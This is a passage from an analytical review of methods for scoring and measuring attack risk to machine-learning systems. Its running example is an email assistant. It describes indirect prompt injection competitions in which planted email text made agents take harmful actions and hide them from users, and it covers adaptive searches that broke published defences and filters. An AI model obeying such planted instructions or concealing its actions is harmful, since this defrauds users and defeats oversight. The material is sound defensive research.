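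Bitton and colleagues limited the graph to one type of threat and two attack techniques to keep it readable. They acknowledge that the tool needs regular maintenance as new attacks appear. The 21 techniques in their 2021 review do not include prompt injection, so an analyst would have to write new rules before the tool could find either of the first two paths to the invoices.

Analysts can do the same work by hand. In February 2026 the Center for Threat-Informed Defense mapped to ATLAS techniques the attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous human oversight. It then drew the sequence of steps to find chokepoints, the techniques that adversaries rely on. On the email assistant's map, the ability to send mail is a chokepoint for the first two paths but not the third.

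### Scoring by expert comparison

Some researchers doubt that general scores are worthwhile. In *Odyssey*, a MITRE report, Winder, Jubinski and colleagues (2021) matched attacks on machine learning to the damage they cause but declined to rate the risks, because risk depends so much on the setting. But a company with three attack paths and a limited budget still has to decide which to deal with first.

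Bitton and colleagues wanted a machine learning equivalent of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which provides the severity scores that accompany the CVE list. They divided an attack's severity into four parts: the access and knowledge the attacker needs, the damage the attack does, how complex it is, and how well it performs. Each part contains more specific attributes. They then set the weights with the analytic hierarchy process, a group decision method in which experts compare two items at a time.

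Experts typically judged which of two capabilities an attacker would find harder to obtain, and by how much, on a nine-level scale. People make such comparisons more accurately than they rank a long list, but the number of pairs grows quickly. Comparing every pair of 20 items takes 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 questions. If the items fall into four groups of five, and experts compare items only within each group and then compare the groups, they need 4 × 10 + 6 = 46 questions.

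The answers go into a table A, in which entry aᵢⱼ records how many times item i outweighs item j. The standard calculation finds the weights w that satisfy A·w = λ·w, where λ is the table's largest eigenvalue. If the n items in the table are perfectly consistent, λ equals n. Otherwise it is larger, and the consistency ratio measures the excess:

CR = (λ − n) / ((n − 1) × RI)

RI is the average value of (λ − n)/(n − 1) for tables filled in at random. Suppose an expert judges that X outweighs Y threefold and Y outweighs Z twofold. X should then outweigh Z sixfold. If the expert gives that answer, the weights are 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11, and the ratio is zero. If the expert says twofold instead, the ratio is about 0.12.

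Eight specialists in cybersecurity and adversarial machine learning completed the questionnaire, and anyone whose ratio exceeded 0.1 had to revise their answers. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.75. Bitton and colleagues, who count anything above 0.6 as strong agreement, averaged the experts' weights and calculated each attack's severity as a weighted average of its attributes.

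The experts considered access to the deployed model file the hardest capability to obtain, and rated tampering and disclosure as worse than denial of service. The scores depended more on what the attacker needs than on impact or success rate. Model extraction and two kinds of evasion therefore scored highest, because they require little more than the ability to send queries. Poisoning scored low despite its impact, because the attacker needs write access to the training data.

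That ranking would mislead the owner of a spam filter that learns from user reports, since anyone with an account can add to its training data. Bitton and colleagues partly allow for this by separating the fixed qualities of an attack from those that depend on the environment. But the weights are still averages of the eight experts' general opinions, which could be wrong even though Kendall's W shows that the experts gave similar answers.

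To score a whole path, Bitton and colleagues multiply impact by likelihood:

Risk(a) = I(a) × LH(a)

If every step on a path has to succeed, the path's likelihood is the product of the steps' likelihoods. If either of two routes is enough, the combined likelihood is LH₁ + LH₂ − LH₁ × LH₂. Both rules assume that the steps or routes are independent. For an ordinary flaw, the likelihood is 0.71, 0.61 or 0.35, depending on whether CVSS rates the complexity of exploiting it as low, medium or high.

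In the demonstration, the query attack had medium performance, which Bitton and colleagues rounded to a likelihood of 0.6. Its impact was 0.33, giving a risk of 0.2. The poisoning path had a likelihood of 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 = 0.15 and an impact of 0.66, giving a risk of 0.1. They concluded that the owner should deal with the query attack first.

That conclusion depends on values the paper gives inconsistently. The printed formula for attacks on models assigns 0.35 to high performance and 0.71 to low, but the worked example uses 0.35 for low. The example makes more sense, since an attack that performs badly should succeed less often. But the printed values would reverse the order, with the poisoning path scoring 0.203 and the query attack 0.201. The two impact values also imply that denial of service is as bad as tampering, although the experts had rated it less severe.

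Breier and colleagues chose a simpler method that adds up weighted scores for an organisation's data, models and security measures. They leave out pairwise comparisons because the number of questions they require might make the method impractical.

### FRAME

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) tries to replace some of this expert judgement with data. It is meant for people who know their own system but not adversarial machine learning. They fill in a questionnaire about one system and one attacker, and the rest is automatic. The questions cover the type of model and data, how easily the attacker could, for example, alter training data, and how much each kind of damage would matter. A language model rewrites the questions to fit the system, so that staff at an online shop read about product reviews rather than "inputs". The framework then converts the answers on feasibility and damage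 to numbers between 0 and 1.

An expert-checked table lists the conditions that each attack requires. Multiplying their scores gives the raw feasibility F(a), which FRAME calculates separately for digital attacks and for physical ones, such as a sticker on a road sign. It then takes logarithms and rescales:

NormF(a) = (log(F(a) + ε) − min) / (max − min)

The minimum and maximum are taken over all listed attacks, and ε is a tiny number that prevents a logarithm of zero.

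The success rate comes from published papers. If a record in the dataset matches both the attack and the system, FRAME uses it. If none does, it relaxes the match step by step and gives the closer groups more weight:

SR(a) = Σ Bᵢwᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Bᵢ is the average success rate in group i and wᵢ is the weight of that group. If a close group averages 60 per cent with weight 2 and a looser one 90 per cent with weight 1, the estimate is 70 per cent. The likelihood for each mode of attack is L = NormF × SR, and the framework combines the two modes into an overall likelihood and a final score out of 10:

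L(a) = 1 − (1 − L_digital)(1 − L_physical)

S(a) = min(10 × L(a) × I(a), 10)

I(a) is the impact. The printed formula multiplies together (1 − severity) for each kind of damage, which is almost certainly wrong because the impact then falls as the damage gets worse. Suppose an attack on the email assistant has a likelihood of 0.4 and causes two kinds of damage, with severities of 0.8 and 0.5. The printed formula gives an impact of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and a final score of 0.4. Subtracting the product from 1, which fits the accompanying description, gives an impact of 0.9 and a final score of 3.6.

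Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six deployed systems, including a malware classifier for email, a traffic controller for mobile networks and a model that decides how prominently a shop displays its customers' reviews. For the review model, the attacker was someone who could pose as a buyer. These were the top five attacks, with their scores before and after a simulated defence, retraining on adversarial examples:

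| Attack on the review model | Damages | Score | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting reviews by trial and error until they rank as desired | Integrity | 5.984 | 1.795 |
| Developing misleading reviews on a substitute model | Integrity | 5.593 | 1.678 |
| Slowing the system, guided by measured delays | Availability | 2.849 | 2.849 |
| Slowing the system, using a substitute model | Availability | 2.737 | 2.737 |
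| Copying the model | Privacy | 2.682 | 2.682 |

The developers and researchers who worked with the review model agreed with the ranking. They worried most about false reviews and expected somebody to notice and fix a slowdown quickly. A panel of three specialists rated the framework's overall accuracy at 9 out of 10, both for this system and on average across all six.

The test was weaker than those figures suggest. The specialists only rated FRAME's output, and approving a plausible list is easier than producing one independently. The people who knew the systems could only agree or disagree. Nobody compared the ranking with one experts had drawn up beforehand, or with the results of real attacks on the six systems. None of the six was a language model that could use tools, so the results are weak evidence of how FRAME would perform on the email assistant.

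The rescaling also uses the minimum and maximum feasibility in each list, so the easiest attack always gets 1, even if it is very difficult. If the company halved the feasibility of every attack, all the logarithms would fall by the same amount and the scores would barely change. The scores can therefore be used to rank attacks on one system, but not to tell whether one system is safer than another or whether risk has fallen below a fixed limit. Shapira and colleagues nevertheless suggest merging the lists from several models into one, which would mix scores from different scales.

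FRAME probably overstates how much retraining reduces risk. It multiplies the old score by the attack's success rate after retraining, but the old score already includes the original success rate. For example, suppose a purely digital attack has a score of 6.0 and retraining lowers its success rate from 75 to 30 per cent. The new score should be 6.0 × 0.30 / 0.75 = 2.4, but FRAME's method gives 6.0 × 0.30 = 1.8.

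### The problem of likelihood

None of these methods estimates how often anyone will attack, although expected annual loss depends on that as well as on how often attacks succeed. Bitton and colleagues score how readily an attacker could exploit each weakness. FRAME multiplies feasibility by the success rate of attacks that researchers chose to make. Microsoft's risk assessment guidance for AI systems defines likelihood by the availability of the model and of attack techniques. But even an easy attack may attract nobody if there is nothing to gain from it.

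Incident records can't yet provide attack rates. Farlow's search of the incident databases worked from 91 cases. ATLAS has even fewer case studies, and MITRE collects them to show how attacks work, not to count them. The Australian guidance cites research that found several organisations had suffered data poisoning, but gives no rate. To calculate one, an analyst would also need to know how many similar systems were running, for how long, and what share of successful attacks their owners noticed.

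The company's own record is even less informative. Suppose its email assistant has run for a year without a known incident, and each year carries the same independent chance p of a successful attack. At 95 per cent confidence, n years without a successful attack rule out only values of p above 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 95 per cent for a single year. A year without a known incident at each of a hundred similar companies would lower that limit to about 3 per cent, but only if those companies had detected every successful attack.

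Many laboratory success rates are available, but they may not apply to deployed systems. Bitton and colleagues acknowledge a gap between attacks in laboratories and in the real world. FRAME's dataset shows evidence of this gap, with digital attacks succeeding more often than physical ones in every field. White-box attacks, a worst case, make up 52 per cent of the records. Researchers also have more reason to publish attacks that work. Computer vision accounts for 56 per cent of the publications, so the framework will often have to estimate success against less studied systems from records that match them only loosely. The records also contain errors, because a language model extracted them from the papers. When Shapira and colleagues checked 50 at random, the average accuracy was 0.8 out of 1.

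Multiplying risk ratings can produce misleading numbers even when the judgements behind them are sound, because nothing fixes how much more "high" is than "medium". Microsoft's example matrix rates model extraction as high in likelihood and low in impact, and inference attacks on training data as medium in both. Scoring low, medium and high as 1, 2 and 3 ranks inference above extraction, 4 to 3, but scoring them as 1, 2 and 5 ranks extraction higher, 5 to 4. Microsoft doesn't multiply its ratings, but FRAME multiplies many answers of this kind and reports the result to three decimal places. The difference between 2.849 and 2.737 for the two ways of slowing the review model is far too small to mean anything.

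The objections to these methods have partial answers. Microsoft offers its ratings as a guide to decisions, and suggests that security architects, machine learning engineers and red team members fill in their own matrix. Bitton and colleagues check judgements for consistency and agreement, which at least exposes careless or idiosyncratic ones. Shapira and colleagues use published success rates rather than guesses, favour close matches, and designed their dataset to take in new papers automatically. They also accept their experts' suggestion that the questionnaire should ask about the number of queries, because a monitoring system may catch an attack that needs thousands.

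These replies justify using the scores to decide what to examine first, but the scores still aren't probabilities, and more papers won't show how many fraudsters will write to a particular company.

It is better to give each uncertain estimate a range and check whether the ranking still holds. The email company might put the yearly chance of a successful attack at between 5 and 40 per cent for the fraudster's message, between 0.5 and 4 per cent for the stolen password, and between 0.1 and 2 per cent for the tampered package. If the damage is about the same on the first two paths, the fraudster's message ranks first whichever values are right. The order of the other two remains uncertain because their ranges overlap and a criminal group with the assistant's credentials could do much more damage. The first range is wide largely because the company doesn't know how often the model would follow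 a stranger's instructions, which it can measure on its own system.

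## Measuring how well a system resists attack

The email company can narrow that range by attacking its own assistant. Testers write messages like those a fraudster might send, put them in a test inbox, ask the assistant to summarise them and count how often it sends an invoice to a stranger. But published success rates for attacks on language models vary from under 1 per cent to 100 per cent, and much of the difference comes from how the testers set up the attack and what they counted.

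### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Researchers who study image classifiers usually report robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model still gets right under attack. Take n test inputs xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, and let S be the set of changes the attacker may make. Then:

Robust accuracy = (1/n) × (number of inputs for which f(xᵢ + δ; θ) gives yᵢ for every δ in S)

Even a small image has too many permitted changes to test them all, so researchers run the best attacks they have and count the inputs on which all of them fail. The result is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because adding a better attack can lower it but never raise it. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of nine sources on robustness testing, reports that in 2020 Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a strong set of attacks, on more than 50 defended models. Robust accuracy was lower than first reported in all but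 one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

Most requests to a language model have no single correct answer, so testers usually report the attack success rate instead of robust accuracy. The two measures are closely related. If a classifier labels 90 per cent of unaltered images correctly and an attack succeeds on a third of those, its robust accuracy against that attack is 60 per cent.

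### What a success rate depends on

Readers need to know six things before they can interpret an attack success rate.

| Condition | What it means for the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Goal | Must an invoice reach the attacker, or is it enough that the assistant tries to send one? |
| Knowledge | Does the attacker know the system prompt and the defences? |
| Access | Can the attacker only send mail, or also see how the assistant responds? |
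| Attempts | How many messages may each attacker send, and does the rate count messages or attackers? |
| Judge | Who or what decides that an attempt succeeded? |
| Scope | Did the testers attack only the model, or the whole assistant with its filters and confirmation step? |

A competition on indirect prompt injection, the email company's main problem, shows how much these conditions matter. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants attacked 13 models over three weeks for a share of $40,000. Gray Swan AI, an AI security company, ran the contest with several AI developers and the British and US governments' AI institutes. All 13 models came out in 2025, so the attack success rates describe that generation, not today's products.

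The 41 scenarios involved agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer screen. In each, the participant controlled part of a single outside source, such as the body of an email, and tried to make the agent take a particular harmful action. One such action was marking a message about a contract deadline as read so that the user would miss it. In most scenarios, the attack also had to stay hidden, so the agent's final message to the user could not reveal it. A program checked whether the agent had taken the action. A language model scored the final message from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and each score had to exceed 7.

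After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. The success rate is therefore 3.2 per cent if measured against all attempts and 12.8 per cent if measured against submissions.

The choice of measure also changes how far apart two models seem to be. These are the results for the most and least robust models in the competition:

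| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success, out of 37 | 13 | 37 |
| Proven attacks that worked when rerun | 2.5% | 45% |

The second row leaves out four scenarios from a trial round. For the third row, the organisers reran 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model. Most of these came from attacks on less robust models, which makes Opus look more robust. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus, whereas attacks that had succeeded against Opus worked on every other model between 44 and 81 per cent of the time.

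The measured success rate also depends on how success is defined. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts and also met the concealment criteria in about 53 per cent of those, giving the reported rate of 8.5 per cent. For the email company, an invoice sent to a stranger is a loss even if the assistant reports it afterwards, so the 16 per cent figure is more relevant.

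Concealment matters more where somebody could still prevent the damage. Klemenc and Trittenbach (2023), in *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks*, write the chance of damage as a product:

P(damage) = P(success) × P(no detection, given success)

If attacks on one upload filter succeed 80 per cent of the time and moderators miss 25 per cent of the altered images, the chance of damage is 20 per cent. If attacks on a second filter succeed 50 per cent of the time but moderators miss 60 per cent of the altered images, the chance is 30 per cent. The second filter is riskier even though attacks on it succeed less often. Standard image benchmarks can't show this, because they assume that people notice every change above a fixed size. Klemenc and Trittenbach also warn against using random changes to estimate the attack success rate, since real attackers search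 for changes that work. Their own estimate covers only attacks the tester simulates and assumes that the attacker can't try inputs on the detector first.

Participants in the competition had only one turn, but they saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which is more than attackers usually know. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the results an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability. That claim is too strong, because the rates average over people of very different ability, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence. An expert with the same knowledge could do better than the average. Participants also attacked agents in simulated settings, so the rates don't show how well a finished product with its own filters and confirmation steps would resist attack.

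Dziemian's co-authors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. These companies helped design the scenarios, and their models were among those tested. Participants saw only anonymised model names, so they could not single out a company, but this could not remove any bias in the scenarios.

### Repeated attempts

A fraudster can send more than one message. The earlier calculation for 100 attempts at 1 per cent works for any number of independent attempts k and any chance of success p. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

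1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

When the chance p that a single attempt succeeds is small, an attacker has an even chance of success after about 0.7/p attempts, or 70 attempts if p is 1 per cent. A defence that halves p only doubles the number of messages a fraudster has to send, which is little protection if messages are free.

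The formula assumes that attempts are independent, like rolls of a die. Real attempts are not, and the error can go either way.

The formula overestimates the risk when some targets are much harder to attack than others. Suppose one employee in 100 has an assistant with a faulty setting that lets every attack through, and everyone else's assistant resists every attack. The average success rate is 1 per cent, but a fraudster who sends 100 messages to one randomly chosen employee still has a 1 per cent chance of success, not the 63 per cent the formula gives. In general, if p varies between targets but stays fixed for each, the average of (1 − p)^k is at least as large as (1 − average p)^k, so using the average rate in the formula makes success look too likely.

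The competition results fit this pattern. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, an average of roughly 324 for each of the 37 scenarios. At a success rate of 0.5 per cent per attempt, the formula gives each scenario an 80 per cent chance of at least one success, so about 30 scenarios should have failed, but only 13 did. Some scenarios were probably much easier to attack than others, although participants chose their own scenarios and uneven effort may explain part of the difference.

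The formula underestimates the risk when attackers learn. One participant in the competition found a template that, with minor changes, produced 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. That participant's chance of success was far higher after the discovery than before it. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against several models rose faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found attacks they could reuse. Over the whole competition, however, successes accumulated fairly steadily.

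Some attackers start with methods that other people have already tested. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by a team from Gray Swan AI, the UK AI Security Institute and others, gives an idea of what such attackers can achieve. It describes a contest in March and April 2025 with almost 2,000 participants, 22 models and 44 scenarios. The organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. The models broke their rules in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios after one attack per scenario, and most broke them in nearly all scenarios after ten. A beginner without a library of proven attacks would do worse.

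The email company can avoid the formula by simulating real attacks. It could hire testers to play fraudsters, give each one a fresh target and 50 messages, show them only what a fraudster would see, and record the share who obtain an invoice. This directly measures the chance of at least one success in 50 messages, including the effect of whatever the testers learn along the way. But 50 messages now produce one result instead of 50, so the company needs far more testing to reach the same precision.

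### Comparing results over time

In the 2025 competition, indirect prompt injections succeeded in 27.1 per cent of cases, compared with 5.7 per cent for direct attacks. In the later competition, the rates for indirect attacks were 0.5 to 8.5 per cent. This difference is not evidence of progress, because the first contest divided successes by user sessions and the second by individual attempts. The second also required concealment in most scenarios and used different models and tasks. The first contest had 62,000 successes in about 1.8 million attempts, a rate of 3.4 per cent per attempt, which is close to the 3.2 per cent in the second.

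Running the same attacks on an old and a new model gives a fairer comparison. When Dziemian and colleagues did this, 45 per cent of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Some of the 2,679 attacks, at most 369, were selected because they had already beaten the older model. Even if all of these worked again, removing them would leave the older model's rate at about 36 per cent, so the newer model did resist the attacks better. But nobody in the competition had tried to find attacks suited to Gemini 3 Pro, and such attacks could succeed much more often.

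More capable models are not reliably more resistant to attack. Across the models in the later competition, the correlation between attack success and scores on a test of difficult science questions was −0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85 per cent on that test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8 per cent against Kimi K2. The relationship was similarly inconsistent in the 2025 competition.

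### Adaptive tests of published defences

New attacks outperform old ones by the most when the attacker knows the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

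Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching change the wording that the model receives. Spotlighting marks the text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any text from outside. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks with planted instructions, standard attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1 per cent of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both. On the same benchmark, the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained on examples of prompt injection, rose from 2 per cent to 96 per cent. PIGuard, a filter that looks for malicious text, did better than most, but attacks still got past it 71 per cent of the time.

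Nasr and colleagues mostly used automated searches, in which a program proposes several texts, scores the system's responses and uses the most successful texts to write the next batch. They set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing it would take. When they attacked filters, the search also received the filter's confidence score, which a fraudster with an ordinary mail account would not see. The email company therefore shouldn't expect 95 per cent of fraudulent messages to succeed. But the results do undermine the original figures of 1 or 2 per cent, which came from attackers who made no effort to get around the defence.

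Tests of the MELON defence separate the effect of an attacker's knowledge from the effect of persistence. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions again. A search for attacks succeeded 76 per cent of the time without any knowledge of this mechanism and 95 per cent of the time with full knowledge of it. Keeping the design secret would have helped a little, but most of the attacks would still have worked.

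Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected group of scenarios and defences, at least one participant succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent. The comparison favours the humans because only one of them had to break a scenario for it to count against the defence. Still, a company that tests only with automated tools can miss attacks that people would find.

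The same study found that automated judges can be unreliable. A judge that is itself a trained model can be fooled, and a search for high scores may find attacks that score well but cause no real harm. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand to rule this out. The organisers of the 2025 competition let participants appeal to human experts. A program can easily check whether an invoice has left the company, so the email company has less need of a judge that interprets text.

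### Weaknesses of fixed benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of tests for comparing systems. It is easy to run and repeat, but a fixed set of attacks becomes less informative with age. AutoAttack, for example, exposed inflated claims about dozens of models in 2020, but a later attack outperformed it on 16 of 20 defended models. Talluri lists eight assumptions that robustness research relies on without testing. The most consequential, in Talluri's ranking, is the belief that a fixed set of attacks can represent safety.

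Reporting averages is another weakness, because an attacker will look for the worst case. Image benchmarks often restrict the attack in only one way, for example by capping how much any single pixel may change. Talluri also tested ten published classifiers under other restrictions, such as a cap on the total change across all pixels. Robust accuracy was 12.3 percentage points lower on average across the different restrictions than under the usual one, and 23.5 points lower under the worst restriction. The gap between average and worst was 11.2 points, although the paper's abstract mistakenly gives it as 23.5.

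Even the worst of these figures can overstate robustness, because each is measured by applying one kind of attack to every image. Suppose a model resists attack A on images 1 to 60 out of 100, and attack B on images 41 to 100. It scores 60 per cent against each. An attacker who can choose between A and B for each image fails only on images 41 to 60, so the model's robust accuracy against that attacker is 20 per cent.

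Talluri is an independent researcher working alone, and all ten models classify small pictures from one collection, CIFAR-10. The exact figures also depend on how large a change each restriction allows. They don't cover language models, but the agent competitions show the same problem. In the 2025 contest, the overall success rate was 12.7 per cent, but direct attempts to make agents take forbidden actions succeeded 4.2 per cent of the time and indirect attempts 36.8 per cent. An email assistant mostly faces indirect attempts because it reads messages from strangers.

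Developers can also tune a system to a test they know. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduced BenchRisk, which scores benchmarks by how well they guard against misleading their users. It covers 57 ways a benchmark can fail and 196 measures against them. Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1 and an initial likelihood of 1. For instance, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like can keep adjusting a model until it passes. McGregor and colleagues rate the severity of this failure at 0.8. Restricting the number of runs reduces its likelihood by 70 per cent, which leaves a risk of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so the benchmark earns 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56 points.

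One of the five categories is longevity, which measures how well a benchmark stays informative over time. Of the 26 benchmarks that McGregor and colleagues scored, 24 scored 28 or less out of 100 for longevity, including six that scored zero. Most of the benchmarks came from academic researchers, who publish their test data so that others can repeat the work. Publication also lets developers train on the data, deliberately or by accident. Similarly, a developer can build a public judge into a product and get a perfect score by suppressing every answer the judge would mark down, rightly or wrongly.

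These scores depend on expert opinion. When five reviewers assessed the same benchmark, they agreed only moderately (0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement). McGregor's team also helped write three of the 26 benchmarks, including AILuminate, which scored highest. Most of the 26 test knowledge, reasoning or bias rather than resistance to deliberate attack. The findings about secrecy and tuning probably apply to attack benchmarks too, because developers have the same incentives there.

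Differences between harnesses make results still harder to compare. A harness is the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and settings during a test. In Dziemian and colleagues' reruns, attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 30 per cent of the time when it could reason at length before answering, and 35 per cent when it could not. Their competition switched off such reasoning for most models but left it on for three, and models that could not process images skipped the computer-screen scenarios. Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure, so they warn against using their results to rank the 12 defences. Developers also report attack success rates in system cards, the documents they publish with new models, but two developers' rates can't be compared unless both used the same harness and the same kind of attacker.

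### Proposed repairs

Nasr and colleagues want researchers to attack their own defences as hard as they can, with full knowledge of the design, and to make it easy for others to attack them too. This avoids relying on outdated attacks, but the result then depends on the testers' skill and effort. An attack may fail because the defence is strong or because the attacker was weak. Only a proof could rule out a better attack, however many attempts fail. Testers also have no agreed standard for how much testing is enough.

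Competitions can stay current by changing their scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues hope to release quarterly updates with new tasks and the latest models. But if the average attack success rate fell from 3 to 2 per cent between rounds, it would be hard to tell whether the models had improved, the tasks had become harder to attack or the best participants had not taken part. Repeating some old attacks in every round would provide a common reference, but those attacks would become outdated, as any fixed set does.

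Keeping benchmark material secret protects the benchmark but limits independent checks. AILuminate and the private version of ARC-AGI, the only two benchmarks with longevity scores above 28, both withhold important material from developers, so outsiders have to trust the organisers. Dziemian and colleagues chose a compromise. They published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models, gave participating developers the attacks on their own models, and gave the full set to the British and US government institutes. The institutes can check the results without making every attack public. Developers can use their share to fix weaknesses, but a later model that resists those attacks may have learned little beyond those examples.

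To stop averages from hiding weak points, testers can report each scenario separately. Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, calculate a risk ρᵢ for each situation a model may meet, and combine them only afterwards, with weights αᵢ that add up to 1 and reflect how likely each situation is:

ρ = Σ αᵢρᵢ

In one example from Schwerdtner and colleagues, a self-driving car has a 0.1 per cent chance of meeting a street sign that someone has tampered with. Suppose its model misreads 2 per cent of ordinary signs and 90 per cent of altered ones. The combined error rate is 0.999 × 2 + 0.001 × 90 = 2.09 per cent, almost the same as the rate for ordinary signs, so the weakness is visible only when the two rates are reported separately. Schwerdtner and colleagues accept this kind of weighting because a very damaging attack that hardly ever happens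 may deserve less attention than a milder problem that occurs every day. That is reasonable for fog and rain, whose frequency doesn't depend on the model's weaknesses. However, the 0.1 per cent is a guess about what attackers will do, and they may tamper with signs more often once they learn that it works 90 per cent of the time.

Talluri proposes quick checks before the main attacks. One tests for gradient masking, where a defence disrupts the gradients that an attack follows and so makes the model seem more robust than it is. Combined with two other signals, this check identified 11 of 12 known cases. But Talluri set the threshold for the main signal using those same 12 cases, so the result doesn't show how well the check would work on new ones.

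Most automated attacks look for one failure at a time, which reveals little about how many others exist. In *ATLAS-AL*, Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry (2026) try to map the whole region of inputs on which an image classifier fails. (The name is unrelated to MITRE's ATLAS catalogue.) Their program queries the classifier, builds a statistical model to predict which other inputs it will fail on, and chooses new queries both at the predicted edge of the failing region and inside it. A second model estimates the first one's errors and corrects for them.

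The method was first tested on artificial functions, where the true failing region could be calculated. On one function with 100 variables and a budget of 650 queries, the program recognised only 23 per cent of the failing region with the correction, up from 9 per cent without it. About 40 per cent of the points it flagged were false alarms. The method also needs a score that shows how close each input came to causing a failure. An assistant that either sends an invoice or doesn't would not readily provide one.

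## Setting a tolerance threshold

The email company can now measure how often a fraudulent message gets its assistant to send out an invoice, but it can't decide from that rate alone whether to leave the assistant switched on. A success rate of 1 per cent hardly matters if one such message arrives in a decade, but it could ruin the company if a thousand arrive every day. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of failures in autonomous language model systems, confirms that existing defences only reduce the risk of prompt injection, so the company can't insist on a rate of zero, and somebody has to choose and justify a higher threshold.

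### From tolerated loss to a success rate

The simplest justification starts from money. Let n be the number of attempts in a year, p the chance that each one succeeds, and h the average loss from a success. The expected annual loss is n × p × h. If the company will tolerate an expected loss of T a year, then:

p ≤ T / (n × h)

In this invented example, the company expects 500 fraudulent messages a year, loses £20,000 each time one succeeds, and will tolerate a loss of £50,000 a year. The highest tolerable success rate is therefore 50,000 / (500 × 20,000) = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent.

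An assistant that only just meets this limit will let through an average of 2.5 attacks a year. The chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92 per cent. At least three attacks will succeed in roughly 46 per cent of years, and the loss will then exceed £50,000 even though the assistant is within its limit. A finance director who agrees to "£50,000 a year" may mistake this long-run average for a ceiling.

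The company can also tolerate a higher success rate if it reduces the damage from each successful attack. If limiting the assistant to one invoice per message cuts h to £2,000, the tolerable rate rises to 5 per cent. At that rate, 25 successful attacks a year would cost the same in total as 2.5 did before.

The estimate of h should include the longer-term costs of an attack as well as its immediate impact. Breier and colleagues distinguish the two, and count lost customers, fines and a fall in the company's market value among the longer-term costs. Leaving these out makes h too small, which sets the limit on p too high.

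The number of attempts is harder to estimate, because the company knows only about the ones it noticed. If n could be anything from 100 to 5,000, the tolerable success rate could be anything from 2.5 per cent to 0.05 per cent. Climate-risk planners have the same difficulty. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a method these planners use, robust decision making, which tests each option against many plausible futures instead of one best guess. The company could apply it by keeping the assistant only if the expected loss stays below £50,000 for every n up to 5,000. The paper adds that hardly anyone has tested such methods on the most advanced AI systems.

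Attackers also respond to success. Fraudsters go back to a target that pays, and they share methods. If n attempts would arrive anyway and each success attracts m more, the total number of attempts is n / (1 − m × p). With m = 100 and p = 0.5 per cent, the 500 attempts become 1,000 and the expected loss doubles to £100,000. Allowing for this gives a stricter limit:

p ≤ T / (n × h + m × T)

For the email company, that is 50,000 / 15,000,000, or about 0.33 per cent. At a success rate of 1 per cent, each success would attract enough attempts to produce another, and the attacks would continue until the company noticed and intervened. Nobody knows m precisely, but the simpler formula assumes it is zero, which is probably wrong.

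Automation could increase n, the number of attempts, much faster than the factors above. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a US policy proposal, warns that AI models will increasingly help adversaries with few resources. A fraudster who used to write 500 messages by hand could use software to write 50,000. Even if the company bought a model that was ten times harder to fool, its expected loss would be ten times larger than before. A limit on p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, therefore needs to specify the n it assumes, and the company needs a way to tell when attempts exceed that number.

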